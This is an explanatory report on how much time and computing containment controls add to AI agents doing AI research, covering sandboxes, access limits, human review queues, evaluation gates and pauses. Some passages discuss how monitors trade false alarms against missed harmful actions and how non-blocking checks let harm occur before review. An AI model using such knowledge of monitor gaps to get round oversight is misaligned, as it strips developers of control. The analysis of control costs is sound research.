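# How much time containment adds to automated AI research

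## Automated AI research and the controls placed on it

Automated AI research is the use of AI agents to build better AI systems. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can write code, run it, read the output and continue for hours with little help. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that develop the most capable models, both run many agents in their research departments. Anthropic had about 30,000 of them working at any one time in August 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research.

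An agent that can use a company's computers can also damage them, or break into someone else's. Developers therefore restrict what agents can reach, have people approve some of their actions, and test new models before training them further or using them. Containment, in the broad sense, means all of these controls. They take calendar time and computing power, and nobody has published an accepted figure for how much. How much they take affects how quickly AI could improve itself, and how much a company with a rival close behind would gain by dropping the controls.

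### One turn of the loop

Identifying where a control slows research requires a list of the research steps. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, provides one. O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 US occupations into tasks, and economists use it to track automation. Its entry for computer research scientists is too coarse to help much. The first task listed is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's researchers wrote their own list in June 2026, with more than sixty tasks in six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The categories form a loop because the findings from one round inform the decisions in the next.

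Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project, published in April 2026, in which agents based on the company's Claude models ran this loop on a small scale. People decided which problem the agents would work on and how to score their answers. They chose an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score is the share of the gap a method recovers between the weak supervisor's own performance (the floor) and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers (the ceiling). With a floor of 60 points and a ceiling of 80, for example, a method that brought the strong model to 75 would recover three quarters of the gap.

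From there the agents took over. In the design step an agent proposed a hypothesis and planned an experiment to test it. Building meant writing the code for that experiment, and running meant executing it on the company's processors. Epoch AI's "run" category is wider than that: it takes in watching runs in progress and rescuing the ones that go wrong, keeping large clusters of machines healthy, and keeping models already in service stable. The agent then analysed the result against the floor and the ceiling and communicated it to other agents working in parallel, and the cycle began again. (Epoch AI suggests that agents may have no need of the summary memos human researchers write, if they can pass information to each other in other ways.)

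Two human researchers had recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. To get a finding from a small experiment into its main model, a company has to repeat the research loop with larger runs, and a failure at any step can hold up the whole process, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

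### How far agents run the loop

Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At level 3, the AI "collaborates" by doing large pieces of the task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads" by completing most of the task from a broad request, while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the output. At level 5, people are involved little or not at all. Anthropic has applied these levels to its own AI research and development. Pistillo and colleagues cite its finding that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and that more than 90% was at level 3 or above. By subtraction, about two thirds of the work was at level 3, under close human direction.

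The index weights tasks by the human working time they take, and it relies partly on ratings that Claude generated, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out. Claude may well overrate its own contribution. The same bias presumably affected the February figure, so it casts less doubt on the steep rise than on the level.

OpenAI instead counts running time in agent-workdays. One agent-workday is eight hours of activity by an agent and any subagents it starts. Before June 2026, the agents in its research organisation ran for less time in total than the people there worked. By mid-August they were running for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, which eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day. The ratio had reached 5.7 when OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report in November.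 These figures don't measure output, since an agent that makes no progress adds as much to the total as one that finds something in the same time.

The Rundown AI reports that in October OpenAI's agents finished, without anyone stepping in, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the gain may come from better choices. Performance varies widely by step. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the same agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the part of the system that runs a finished model. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text OpenAI's agents produced between January and August. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers credited people with the sampled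 ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents have advanced furthest in the middle of the research loop, and people still make most of the decisions.

The best evidence on whether the models themselves improve faster as a result is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About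 Twice as Fast* (2026), they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

The estimate relies on a composite benchmark index. Scores on the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the 1.9 to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR guessed AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it.

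Those two numbers give a rough estimate of the research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI progress is than it would be without AI help. If the old pace is 1, the present pace is 2. If AI supplies 80% of the increase, the pace without it would be 1.2, and the speed-up is 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7. This estimate ignores any help AI gave before October 2025 and is subject to all the uncertainty in METR's range.

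Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version of the same report called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The difference is trivial against a range of 1.3 to 3, but it could matter where a safety rule depends on how far AI has automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had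 already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### The five controls

Developers use five main kinds of control on agents that do this work, and each acts at a different place in the loop.

| Control | What it is | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | A computing environment cut off from other systems, in which an agent's actions can do only limited harm | Build and run |
| Access limit | A rule about which models, data, passwords or machines an agent or a researcher may use | Design, build and run |
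| Human review | A person reads an agent's plan, code, activity or results and can reject them | Between build and run, and again after analyse |
| Evaluation gate | A set of tests that a model must pass before the company trains it further, uses it internally or releases it | Between analyse and the next decide |
| Pause | A halt to a whole class of work until the company lifts it | Run |

Sandboxes and access limits overlap in practice. A sandbox restricts everything that runs inside it, whereas an access limit can apply to a single model or user. When OpenAI saw early signs in August 2026 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it required that model to run in higher-security research environments and let researchers keep using other models. This involved three of the five controls, because test evidence led to an access limit that took the form of a stricter sandbox. Pauses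 are the bluntest and rarest of the five. The main recent case came that same summer, when OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts) on its newest models for two weeks.

In an experiment like Anthropic's supervision project, the sandbox and access limits would apply on every turn, because the agents constantly write and run code. Human review would apply less often, at points the company had chosen. An evaluation gate would apply only if the company used the method to train a new model and then wanted to deploy it. The time a control adds therefore depends on both how often it acts and how long it takes each time.

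### Delay, overhead and blocking checks

Controls can add wall-clock delay and compute overhead. Wall-clock delay is the extra calendar time a piece of work takes from start to finish, however many machines it uses. Compute overhead is the extra processor time a company uses because of the control. Which of these a check adds depends largely on whether it is blocking. Work must wait for a blocking check but continues while a non-blocking check runs.

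If ten agents had shared the supervision project's 800 hours evenly, it would have taken 80 hours by the clock. A second model that read all their work as they did it, at a tenth of the project's computing bill, would have added $1,800 and no delay. A rule that stopped all ten agents for twelve hours overnight until a person approved the next stage would have added 15% to the calendar time and almost nothing to the bill. This example is invented, but real controls also differ in how much time and expense they add. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to the company's code before it can merge, so the review is a blocking check but doesn't need a person. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors, AI systems that scan agents' activity for harmful behaviour, flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read around 50 of them, so very little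 of the agents' work can be waiting for those readers.

Non-blocking checks add little delay, but they give up some protection because an agent may have done the harm before anyone looks. When research moves faster, the same delay from a blocking check holds up more progress. If METR's central estimate is right, a one-week halt to all of Anthropic's model development would forgo about as much progress as a two-week halt would have before October 2025.

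### Waiting for permission and waiting for direction

Agents spend much of their time idle, around 80% of it in Claude sessions according to one Anthropic figure, and much of this idle time has a cause other than containment. Pistillo and colleagues divide the decisions people still make into direction-setting, which means choosing research questions and experiments, and authorization, which means approving steps whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if the decision were wrong. An agent can wait for either, and the two kinds of waiting look the same in a log of idle hours.

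One way to separate them is to ask which waits would remain if the company trusted the agent completely to do no harm. Someone would still have had to choose the problem in the supervision project. People would still step in to put agents back on course, as they did at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI in the six months to July. Those waits exist because agents are not yet good enough at choosing what to do. But Anthropic describes how Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Most of the wait for the engineer's answer would disappear with complete trust, so it counts as time added by containment.

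Many controls serve other purposes besides containment. Approval for an expensive training run is authorization in Pistillo and colleagues' sense, but even a perfectly safe agent would have to compete for the money and chips. Reviewers who read an agent's code look for ordinary bugs as well as sabotage. An estimate of the time containment adds should count only the part of each wait that exists because the agent might do harm, and companies do not publish their waiting times in a form that lets this part be separated.

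If models keep getting better at choosing the next research step, agents are also likely to wait less for direction, and permission will make up more of the remaining wait. Anthropic tested its models on 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. It showed the models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answers with what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked moments where the human choice left room for improvement, so the test does not show that models choose better than researchers in general. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

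## How a control turns into delay

### Why a fixed step weighs more as the rest speeds up

Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck, which is an application of Amdahl's law. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about how far extra processors can shorten a computation, but it holds for any work in which some steps get faster and others don't.

Take a project that originally lasts a time T. AI cannot speed up a fraction f of it, and does the remaining fraction, 1 − f, s times as fast. The fixed part still takes fT, and the rest now takes (1 − f)T/s. The total speed-up S is the old time divided by the new time:

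S = T / (fT + (1 − f)T/s) = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

As s grows, (1 − f)/s approaches zero, so S approaches but never exceeds 1/f. If human approvals take a tenth of the original time, agents that work ten times as fast make the whole project 5.3 times as fast, and even faster agents can never make it more than ten times as fast. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to AI-assisted work, with AI agents in place of processors and the novel part of a task, which needs human thought, as the fixed fraction.

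Amdahl's law leaves very little room for waiting when research goes very fast. AI 2027, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, assumed that research would go 250 times as fast once AI was vastly better at it than the best human researcher. At that pace, a year's work takes about a day and a half, including every step that AI can't speed up. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* questions whether AI could speed up every activity in AI research, including cleaning data, managing training runs and evaluating safety. In the comments, one of the forecast's authors replied that the analysis already took bottlenecks into account. The critic agreed that the objection rested mostly on a misreading of the forecast's milestones, which describe AI that beats people at nearly everything a researcher does. That resolves the objection for tasks that are slow because AI is bad at them, but approvals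 are slow because the company requires a person to give them, and more capable agents don't change that rule.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the amount of work stays the same, but AI may reduce it. In an example from AI 2027, implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up, but AI chooses experiments so much better that progress still more than doubles. Better choices would also reduce the delay from containment, because a company that needs half as many experiments to reach a result also needs half as many approvals.

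When AI speeds up a task, researchers can also do more of it. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) used this figure and standard economic assumptions to conclude that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree, and the result assumes that a new line of code is as good as an old one. If coding had taken half of researchers' time and the mix of tasks had stayed the same, Amdahl's law would have limited the gain to a factor of two. But extra code can replace some of the thinking. For example, an agent can try six designs so that a person doesn't have to work out which is best. Extra code can't replace an approval, so Amdahl's law describes a blocking check better than it describes most research tasks.

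### One turn of the loop in hours

Suppose that on each turn of the research loop the agents spend 4 hours designing an experiment and writing its code, the experiment runs for 20 hours, and the agents then wait 8 hours for a person to approve the next step. The wait lengthens the turn from 24 hours to 32, an increase of 33%.

One employee quoted by Anthropic estimates that models implement, test and evaluate ideas an order of magnitude faster than before. If the agents' 4 hours shrink tenfold to 24 minutes, the turn takes 20.4 hours without the approval and 28.4 with it, so the same wait now adds 39%. The percentage rises only a little because the experiment takes up most of the turn and runs no faster.

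Agents can also shorten experiments. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. On average, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Code that engineers have already tuned for large runs presumably has much less room for improvement. But if the 20-hour experiment shrank to 2 hours, the approval would take most of the turn.

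| Agents' work | Experiment | Turn without approval | Turn with 8-hour approval | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 20 hours | 24 hours | 32 hours | 33% |
| 0.4 hours | 20 hours | 20.4 hours | 28.4 hours | 39% |
| 0.4 hours | 2 hours | 2.4 hours | 10.4 hours | 333% |

A non-blocking check adds no waiting time in any of these rows, because the agents start the next turn while the reviewer reads. Time is lost only when the reviewer says no and the company throws away the work the agents did in the meantime. If that happened on one turn in twenty and wasted eight hours each time, the average loss would be 24 minutes a turn, or less than 2% of a 24-hour turn.

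A company can also require approval less often while still making the agents wait for it. One approval for every five turns would add an average of 1.6 hours to each turn, or about 7% in the first row. But the reviewer would have to approve experiments that the agents had not designed yet, and could do little more than set limits on things like how much computing the agents may use and which systems they may reach.

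### How a review queue behaves

A request that a reviewer can read in half an hour may take eight hours to come back, because it spends the rest of the time waiting behind other requests. The queue grows long well before the reviewer's time is fully used.

The simplest queueing model has one reviewer, who takes requests in order of arrival. Requests arrive at random, and review times vary widely around an average, R. Utilisation, ρ, is the share of the reviewer's time spent on reviews. The time in the system, W, is the average time from when an agent submits a request to when the reviewer decides it.

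A new request has to wait for the reviews ahead of it and then for its own. By a general result called Little's law, the average number of requests in the system is the arrival rate multiplied by W. Each of them takes R to review, and the arrival rate multiplied by R is the utilisation, so the reviews ahead take ρW in total. That gives W = R + ρW, which rearranges to:

W = R / (1 − ρ)

When a reviewer is busy 80% of the time, a request takes five times as long as the review itself, including the wait. At 95%, it takes twenty times as long. For a half-hour review, the totals are 2.5 hours and 10 hours. The busier reviewer handles only 19% more requests, but each takes four times as long, because requests arrive in clumps and a reviewer with little spare time needs a long while to clear them.

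Real waits can be shorter or longer than those in the model. Requests would spend half as long in line if every review took exactly the same time. If nobody reviews at night, a request that arrives at the end of the day can wait sixteen hours before anyone opens it.

The 8-hour wait in the worked example can arise even when each review takes half an hour. Suppose people working in shifts keep one review desk open day and night and can decide 16 requests every eight hours. If 15 arrive in that time, utilisation is 94% and requests take an average of 8 hours from arrival to decision. If 12 arrive, utilisation is 75% and the average falls to 2 hours, which would add 8% to the 24-hour turn instead of 33%.

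Faster agents send the desk more requests. At 32 hours a turn, 60 loops running side by side would send 15 requests a shift. In the table, making the agents ten times as fast cuts the turn to 28.4 hours, but at that pace the 60 loops would send almost 17 requests a shift and the desk can decide only 16. The average turn therefore cannot fall below 30 hours, including at least 9.6 hours waiting for approval. The table understates the delay because it holds the wait at 8 hours, which is realistic only if the company adds reviewers as the agents speed up. More agents can also mean more review between agents. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), one AI researcher worried that automated workers might "just create more work for each other" by having to review each other's code.

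False alarms lengthen the queue in the same way, because each one uses as much of the reviewer's time as a real alarm and delays every case behind it. Suppose the desk's only job is to clear agents that an automated monitor has halted, and that the monitor checks 1,200 actions a shift, nearly all of them harmless. If it wrongly flags 1% of them, the desk receives 12 cases, and each is cleared after 2 hours on average. If it wrongly flags 1.25%, the desk receives 15 cases, and each is cleared after 8 hours on average.

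When harmful actions are rare, most alarms will be false even with a good monitor. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor catches every harmful action, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 100 false alarms for every real one. The company could make the monitor less sensitive to shorten the queue of alarms, but more harmful actions would get past it.

### Parallel work and dependent experiments

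A company that runs many loops at once can advance one while another waits. Suppose it has enough processors for 20 experiments at a time. Each experiment takes 20 hours, so on average one finishes every hour, or 24 a day. Without approvals, the company needs 24 loops to keep the processors busy, 20 with an experiment running and 4 with agents preparing the next one. With an 8-hour approval, it needs 32 loops, because 8 are always waiting for approval. If it has eight more worthwhile lines of research, it still finishes 24 experiments a day.

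Suppose that ten experiments form a chain, with the design of each depending on the result of the one before. The chain takes 240 hours (ten days) without approvals and 320 hours (more than thirteen days) with them, however many other loops the company runs. Project managers use the term "critical path" for the chain of dependent steps that determines the shortest time a project can take. A delay to an experiment on that path delays the project by the same amount. But an 8-hour wait today doesn't delay the project if the experiment's result isn't needed until next week.

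*The Novelty Bottleneck* uses Gustafson's law, a 1988 counterpoint to Amdahl's law, to draw a similar distinction. In that view, a company uses extra agents to take on more routine problems in the same time rather than to finish a fixed set sooner. A delay may therefore not show up in total output. The number of finished experiments, or the count of agent-workdays that OpenAI publishes, could stay the same even if the company's next model arrived a month later.

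Training runs and experiments consist partly of computations that must wait for earlier ones, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. More processors let a company run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each one finish sooner. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* gives an example with H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Five years of training on 50,000 H100s uses the same total processor time as a tenth of a year on 2.5 million, but a company can replace the first with the second only if it can divide the run among that many chips.

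The number of useful parallel loops is also limited, because the eight extra loops in the example hide the approval delay only if they do something new. Trammell argues that a very large population of AI researchers helps only as far as they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results and combine their work. Agents that share the same model tend to share its biases, which makes them more likely to duplicate work. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents one well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when extra agents start to repeat each other's work. Researchers have barely studied this, so nobody can say how much approval delay a company could hide by running more loops.

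### Waiting for processors

Waiting for approval slows research little when experiment compute, the processors available for research experiments, is the scarce input. Suppose an experiment has to wait 10 hours for free processors. An 8-hour review adds no delay if it happens during that wait, but it adds the full 8 hours if the experiment can join the queue only after approval. One researcher Forethought interviewed said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. The rule for when experiments can join the queue could therefore matter as much as the speed of the review.

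Compute overhead slows research more in the same conditions. If a monitor or a test suite takes 5% of the processors in a fully used cluster, the company in the earlier example finishes 22.8 experiments a day instead of 24, and starting more loops doesn't help. A company with idle processors can run the extra checks on them and lose almost no experiments, but it loses more from each hour its agents spend waiting.

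Compute may not remain the main limit on the speed of AI research. Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI improves its own software on a roughly fixed stock of chips, argue that compute will hold progress back because researchers have to run experiments to learn what works. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that thinking can replace computing more easily in AI research than economists' estimates for other fields suggest. If agents learn to get the same results from smaller experiments, the queue for processors becomes shorter than the wait for approval, and approval starts to add delay.

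### How researchers divide their time

The 4 hours of agent work and 20 hours of running in the example are invented. Interviews with AI researchers contain few measurements, but they show that real projects vary widely.

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. Six stressed the importance of planning and forming hypotheses, but their descriptions suggested that this takes little time. All eight said engineering and debugging took a lot of time, and one estimated that debugging took up about 70% of coding time. They disagreed about how much time an agent would save them if it could carry out well-defined experiments alone. One said 60% of their time, and another said "hours or days in a multi-month project". Those who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them, whereas those who worked on large ones found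 running them a serious challenge.

Survey percentages are rarer. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) reports a survey of 31 PhD students in computer systems research, a neighbouring field, which found that they spent 21.5% of their effort on designing algorithms and 20.1% on evaluating them.

Both sets of answers mainly describe people's work. An experiment that runs all weekend takes two days but perhaps only ten minutes of a researcher's attention, so run time can fill far more of a project than these answers suggest. Agents have also taken over much of the coding since Owen's interviews. Anthropic now says that writing code and running experiments takes almost no human time, though it still uses compute. As agents speed up the engineering, run time makes up a larger share of the project's total time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says one obstacle to faster research is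 the long time it takes to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model.

In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies about the calendar time research takes. It asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each person at the company, each thinking 30 times as fast, while computing power kept growing at its usual rate. Most said the main constraint would be how long experiments take to run. They thought small experiments, which take longer to code than to run, would speed up the most. An approval wait would therefore add proportionally more time to a small experiment than to a large one, and a company that exempted small experiments would avoid the largest proportional delays.

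Each researcher also considered a past project that had lasted at least a month. One thought theirs would go 50% faster in the imagined company, and another thought theirs would go ten times as fast. If the copies speed up all the human work 30 times, Amdahl's law implies that about two thirds of the first project's original time could not be shortened, compared with 7% of the second's. Approvals that took a tenth of the original project time would add 15% to the first project's shortened time and double the second's. These are guesses about an imaginary company, and they include gains from choosing better experiments, so the fractions don't measure run time alone. They do show that the same control could cause a proportional delay several times larger in one project than in another.

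More recent interviews also point to compute as a limit, though less uniformly. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a possible limit on automated research in 11 of the interviews, and data in 5. One researcher at a frontier company called human time "a very key constraint on progress" and expected it to stop being one once models could evaluate their own answers well enough. Human time would still be a constraint after that at a company that requires a person to approve every turn.

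## Sandboxes and restricted computing environments

A sandbox adds a little time to every command an agent runs but doesn't require anyone's attention, whereas an approval adds hours to a few decisions. The added time depends on how the sandbox separates the agent's code from the rest of the machine. Developers mostly choose between ordinary containers, containers with a filtered system interface, and small virtual machines. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* describes such systems as a spectrum, based on how much of the operating system's work is done in an isolated environment instead of on the shared machine.

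### What happens when an agent runs a program

Suppose an agent writes a short Python script that reads a data file and fits a model to it. The script can use the disk or the network only by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel does the work and returns the result.

To run the script in an ordinary container, the machine first fetches and unpacks an image, which is a bundle of the files and software the script needs. The kernel then starts the script with its own view of the files, the network and the running programs. The script's system calls go straight to the machine's kernel at almost full speed, so nearly all the lost time comes before the script starts. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel, so code that exploits a bug in it may be able to take over the machine.

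A filtered system interface puts another program between the script and the kernel. In gVisor, Google's version, that program is the Sentry, which imitates Linux. Start-up takes about as long as for an ordinary container, but each system call takes one of three routes. The Sentry handles some calls itself. It passes others, such as a request to read an open file, to the real kernel. The Sentry has no permission to open files, so it has to go through a second program, the Gofer, to open one outside the sandbox. The script therefore loses the most time when it opens many small files.

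A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel. The host machine sets aside some memory, creates a few simulated devices and boots that kernel, which starts the script. The script's system calls then stay inside the virtual machine. The microVM loses time while booting and whenever data passes through the simulated disk or network card. Firecracker, Amazon's microVM system, boots in about 125 milliseconds and adds about 3 MB of memory per machine, according to Lin's summary of the 2020 Firecracker paper (*Paper Notes*, 2026).

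### Measured overheads

The most detailed measurements of gVisor come from *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), which compared it with ordinary Docker containers on a server with two eight-core processors and 128 GB of memory.

| Operation | Ordinary container | gVisor |
|---|---|---|
| Create and remove a container | 1.01 seconds | 1.12 seconds |
| Simple system call | 0.29 microseconds | 0.63 microseconds |
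| Open and close a file in the sandbox's own memory | – | 28.4 microseconds |
| Open and close a file outside the sandbox | 2.4 microseconds | 518 microseconds |
| Download a 1 GB file | Full speed | About 34% of full speed |

Opening a file outside the sandbox took 216 times as long under gVisor, but still only half a millisecond. A script that opened 10,000 such files would lose about five seconds. Importing a Python package opens many files, and imports usually took two to four times as long as in an ordinary container. When Young and colleagues put the packages in the sandbox's own memory, imports ran 40% to 70% faster than when the packages were stored outside it.

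These figures are seven years old, and gVisor has changed since. gVisor's *Rootfs Overlay* (2023) describes a layer that holds changes to the container's files in memory, so fewer requests go through the Gofer. In the same year, gVisor (2023) also changed how the Gofer serves local files, after finding that it added "significant overhead". Intercepting system calls still takes time. gVisor (2021) reported that this took about 800 nanoseconds in production at the payments company Ant, compared with 70 for an ordinary call.

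For an agent, it is more useful to compare gVisor's delays with the time the model takes to respond. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes healthcare agents running under gVisor, which added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20% to 40% to the time for reading files from start to end. Each model response took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so the extra time made no practical difference. The file-reading figure does not show how much gVisor has improved at opening files, because reading large files in one go was never its weak point.

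### Loading software takes longer than isolating it

Most of the wait for a new sandbox has little to do with security. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li et al., 2026) timed a container whose image held three large Python packages. On a machine without the image, the container took 17.4 seconds to become ready over a fast network link, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the layer with the packages.

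*Sandman*, by Yan, Wang and colleagues at Amazon (2026), describes a service that created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks for training runs in which models learned to write code. In one set of recorded tests, a sandbox took 17.4 seconds to create if the machine had to fetch the image and 4.1 seconds if it already had a copy.

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 144 software tasks on a 24-core machine and found that start-up took 31% to 48% of the total time, or roughly two and a half to four minutes at the median task length of about eight minutes. They used ordinary containers and didn't count the time spent downloading images. Start-up was slow mainly because Podman, which managed the containers, had to change the recorded ownership of the files in images of 3 to 17 GB.

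A microVM can start faster than an ordinary container, even though it provides stronger isolation. In Yan and colleagues' tests, one system restored a microVM from a snapshot, a saved copy of a running machine's memory, in 0.08 seconds. Three systems that created ordinary containers took between 1.45 and 2.46 seconds, though their containers were larger. But rented cloud machines are often virtual machines already, and running microVMs inside them requires special support. Amazon's service uses ordinary containers, and its engineers don't claim that these would stop a malicious program from attacking other programs on the same machine.

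Even a fully trusted agent would need its software loaded and a clean environment for each attempt, so that one experiment doesn't affect the next. Only the extra time for stricter isolation counts as time added by containment. In Young and colleagues' test, stricter isolation added a tenth of a second per container. At Amazon, rules restricting traffic into and out of each sandbox raised the creation time from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds.

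### Why the same slowdown can vanish or dominate

Training runs mostly use GPUs, the chips that do the calculations for AI models. While a GPU processes one batch of data, the machine's ordinary processors can load the next, so a sandbox that slows loading delays the run only if loading a batch takes longer than processing one. Suppose each batch takes the GPU 300 milliseconds to process and normally takes 20 milliseconds to load. If the sandbox makes loading ten times slower, it takes 200 milliseconds and the run loses no time. If loading becomes twenty times slower, it takes 400 milliseconds, so the GPU waits 100 milliseconds for each batch and the run takes a third longer.

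The delay makes up a larger share of a short coding task than of a long calculation. Suppose a test needs 3 seconds to import its packages and 2 seconds to run. If the imports take three times as long, the test takes 11 seconds instead of 5, and the agent can't choose its next edit until it sees the result. Google Cloud lists programs with many imports and programs that build software from source code as examples of work that depends heavily on file access, and an agent repairing research code runs both often.

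Sivaraman and colleagues recorded an agent's work on three sets of data-analysis tasks, then reran the same code with a faster way of starting sandboxes. The work finished 13 times as fast on the set with short snippets of code, but only 1.2 times as fast on the other two, where the code ran for longer. These times exclude the model's inference time, and including it would make the gains smaller.

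Sandboxing systems differ less in relative speed on heavier tasks. Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared a single container, a hosted sandbox, a cluster of containers and cloud virtual machines. The slowest took up to 110 times as long as the fastest to run a trivial command from a cold start, but only about 1.9 times as long on a task that included copying a code repository, applying a fix and running tests. The researchers work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, and the hosted sandbox had the fastest cold start.

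Over 150 actions, the slowest system took 42.5 seconds and the fastest took 23.4, again excluding the model's thinking time. A million such attempts would take 5,316 more hours of machine time on the slowest system than on the fastest. This is more a compute overhead than a delay, because spreading those hours evenly over 10,000 machines would add about half an hour of elapsed time.

In Amazon's training runs, only part of the sandbox delay reaches the GPUs, because many attempts run side by side and the model learns from finished ones while others wait for a sandbox. Yan and colleagues traced which attempt the training process was waiting for at each step. Waiting for the agents' own sandboxes took at most 0.9% of the time. Waiting for the fresh sandboxes used to grade their work took 4.5% to 6.8%, and running the tests took another 8% to 11% when the system ran them once.

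Preparing the grading sandboxes in advance cut the average wait from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 seconds. Training steps after the first were 8.7 seconds shorter on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 38 seconds shorter to 21 seconds longer. The prepared sandboxes used 2.46 times as much reserved processor time. With only three pairs of runs, the experiment couldn't show whether shorter waits made training faster.

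### Confidential computing on GPUs

Containers and microVMs limit what an agent's code can reach, but they don't protect data from someone who controls the host machine. Confidential computing adds that protection. Data arrives at the chip encrypted, and the chip decrypts it in memory that the rest of the machine cannot read, then encrypts the results before they leave. A company can use this to protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, even if an intruder or an agent has taken over the host machine.

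Current chips do not provide all of this protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for the strictest of five security levels that the research institute RAND (2024) defined for AI developers. It notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the machine's main processor to isolate their memory, and that commercial products are not designed to resist physical attacks. RAND (2024) called the technology feasible in the near term but not ready for production.

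Most of the lost time should come from encrypting and decrypting data at the edge of the chip, because the chip computes on unencrypted data. If this doubled transfer times, an experiment that spent 2% of its time waiting for transfers would take 2% longer, and one that spent 30% would take 30% longer. The draft standard also requires encryption between chips, so a large training run, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results, could lose more time than a small experiment on one chip. Without measurements from a working research cluster, any single percentage for this overhead is an assumption.

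### When an agent loses access

A strict sandbox also takes resources away from the agent, as OpenAI's hardened environment and Anthropic's network restrictions did in 2026. A missing file or package can stop an experiment, but benchmarks of start-up time and system calls don't measure this effect.

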